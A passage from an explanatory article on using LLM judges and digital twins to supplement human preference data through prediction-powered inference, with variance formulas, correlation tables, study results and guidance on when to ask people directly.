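where sd is the standard deviation. In the example, the 200 answers alone have a margin of 6.8 points. The best weight reduces it to 6.0, but λ = 1 would raise it slightly, to 6.9. Giving a mediocre judge full weight can therefore be worse than ignoring it.

After correction, the judge that reversed the ranking is the more useful of the two. Correction removes a constant bias, so a judge's usefulness then depends only on how well its verdicts correlate with users' preferences. That correlation is 0.48 for this judge and 0.39 for the judge with even errors.

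*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's conditions. The people who answer must resemble those who don't. If users with strong opinions are more likely to reply, the correction will be wrong, and so will an average of the replies alone. The judge must not have learned from the answers used to correct it, because it would then look more accurate on those people than on everyone else. A correction also applies to only one comparison, so if the company rewrites South's opening phrases, it has to measure the judge's lean again.

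With very small samples, the adjustable method can do worse than human answers alone. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data showing that it does better only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.21 for 25 people. One common variance formula can hide this failure. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), if an analyst chooses the weight and estimates the variance from the same few answers, the formula always reports a smaller variance than human answers alone would give, even when the judge is worthless. Choosing the weight on separate data avoids this.

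When there are more than two systems to compare, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a separate weight for each pair, so its verdicts count heavily where it predicts people's preferences well and hardly at all elsewhere. The method also accounts for public leaderboards showing some pairs to voters more often than others. It reports a range of possible ranks for each system, which is useful because a single rank can be very uncertain. On the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies, the top model in October 2026 could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

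### What a correlated judge is worth

With unlimited free verdicts and the best weight, n/N shrinks to zero and the variance becomes (1 − r²) × var(y)/n. Each human label is then worth 1/(1 − r²) labels. For a company that can afford to ask 1,000 people, this means:

| Correlation between verdicts and answers | Worth of one label | 1,000 people count as | People needed to match 1,000 without a judge | Margin for an even split |
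|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.10 points |
| 0.20 | 1.04 | 1,042 | 960 | 3.04 points |
| 0.37 | 1.16 | 1,159 | 863 | 2.88 points |
| 0.70 | 1.96 | 1,961 | 510 | 2.21 points |

Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between people and their GPT-4.1 twins. At that level, the company could skip 40 of its 1,000 people, but it would also need profiles for everyone else whose preferences the judge predicts. The Twin-2K-500 panel cost $37 per person, and at that rate 10,000 new profiles would cost $370,000. Using the judge this way therefore makes sense only for a company that already has the profiles.

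The middle figure corresponds to a typical judge of chatbot replies. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons. If each side wins about half the time, the correlation is twice the agreement minus one, or 0.37. A correlation of 0.70 would require 85% agreement.

Reported gains are mostly near the middle of the table or lower. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat people's answers as the gold standard and model predictions as extra, possibly informative, observations. As Hullman and colleagues recount, they added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which made the human sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In another project, on two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision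 in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a larger gain. One way of using a model's predictions in a trial improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by nearly 50%, which requires a correlation of about 0.58 by the formula above.

An evaluator can estimate the correlation r from the labels already collected, but not very precisely. With 300 people and a measured correlation of 0.20, the true correlation could be from about 0.09 to 0.31, so a label could be worth between 1.01 and 1.10.

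### Can digital twins replace some of the people?

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether twins could make up for missing participants. It used 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data and the GPT-4.1-mini predictions that the dataset's creators had released. Each experiment compared two conditions, such as two descriptions of the same choice.

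The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was calculated after subtracting the average of each condition. Otherwise, a twin could seem informative merely because both people and twins gave higher answers in one condition. Twins can reduce the number of people needed only if they predict who answers higher or lower than others in the same condition.

The median correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled was only 0.028, and ten of the 12 correlations were below 0.10. In the framing experiment, which varied how the choice was described, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins. That is a successful replication by the usual standard, but the correlation was 0.003, so the twins could not have stood in for individual people. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment on proportion dominance, the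 tendency to care more about the share of people helped than the number. The twins' average effect there was in the wrong direction, so a researcher who used them alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Correcting their answers could still have reduced the number of participants needed by up to 6.7%.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins could supply the missing precision if a study recruited only 90% of its planned participants. By the formula for the worth of a label, this requires an r² above 0.10, or a correlation above about 0.32. In 500 random samples for each experiment, each the size of the original study, the twins never made up the shortfall. In a smaller design, with 114 of a planned 128 people, they succeeded in 17.8% of samples for proportion dominance and at most 3% for any other experiment. The 17.8% is partly luck, since a sample could succeed only if its correlation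 was well above the 0.26 in the full data.

These classic experiments had little obvious connection to the twins' profiles, so Wang and colleagues added an easier test. In a 2020 study, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Both sides overestimated the other's hostility, by 24 to 38 points depending on the measure. Party membership is directly relevant here, and each of the six models had that information.

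The correlations were higher, and GPT-5.4 did best at predicting individuals, with an average correlation of 0.22. Qwen3.8-27B had a lower correlation, 0.19, but was the best model for averages. It missed the real exaggerations by 15.8 points on average, compared with 23.3 for GPT-5.4. Combining predictions with people's answers reduced the variance by at most 6.9%, using a weight calculated from the full human sample. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from limited labels, the result was often less precise than people's answers alone.

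Human answers were much more useful for correcting the averages. In a version where the models had nine facts about each person, 25 human labels reduced GPT-5.4's average error from 26.5 points to 14.5, and 500 reduced it to 3.7. Llama 4 Scout's error stayed near 29 points regardless of the number of labels. The correction in this version came from the 2020 participants' answers, but the predictions were for members of the Twin-2K-500 panel, who had never answered these questions. The errors therefore measure distance from the 2020 answers, and nobody knows how close the corrected estimates were to the panel's own views.

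Wang and colleagues tested one released set of twins and one political topic, and they accept that other designs might do better. None of their tests involved choosing between chatbot replies. For that task, GPT-5.2's 68% agreement suggests a stronger correlation. If that correlation comes mostly from obvious differences in quality, it would help the company estimate how often North wins but reveal little about the driver.

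### When to ask the person instead

The correction changes the average but not the individual verdicts. After the company adjusts North's share to 60%, the judge is still wrong about the same people, possibly including the driver.

For a single choice, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong choice > cost of asking

where p is the probability that the judge is right. If the driver's software agent is 80% sure which hotel room he wants, and changing a booking costs £60, acting without him costs £12 on average. A text message costs him half a minute. If it picks the wrong necklace answer, he loses a few seconds of reading, and a question about which he prefers would take him just as long. The value of p should come from the judge's record on similar cases in the labelled sample, not from its stated confidence.

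Hullman and colleagues question whether a model judge is useful when the target is a group average. An evaluator needs human answers to measure the judge's bias, and enough answers to do that may be enough to estimate the average without the judge. If answers from 1,000 people already give a margin of error of 3.1 points, few decisions will depend on reducing it to 2.9. The judge is more valuable when each human answer is expensive, as in a medical trial, or when the judge predicts people unusually well.

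A model judge can also help decide what to ask people. A company with 20 possible designs for an assistant could have the judge compare them all, then test the most promising few with users. Hullman and colleagues consider this kind of exploratory use less risky, but it still produces false leads. In one large replication project they cite, models produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had found none. The company should also test a few designs that the judge ranked low, to check whether it wrongly rejected any.

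When the person cannot answer, like the unconscious patient, the evaluator can still validate the judge on similar patients who can.

The company still has to ask some people once a judge is in use. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of a person comparing a given pair of systems falls towards zero, no method can estimate that pair's win rate with the usual gain in precision as data accumulates. Their proof assumes that people's choices are partly unpredictable, which the retests confirm. But in their simulations, a good judge let a platform show expensive models less often, which cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision. The chatbot company could show both replies to a random 1% of users and record which they choose. Those choices would also reveal when a new version of the judge, or of South, had changed the size of the lean.
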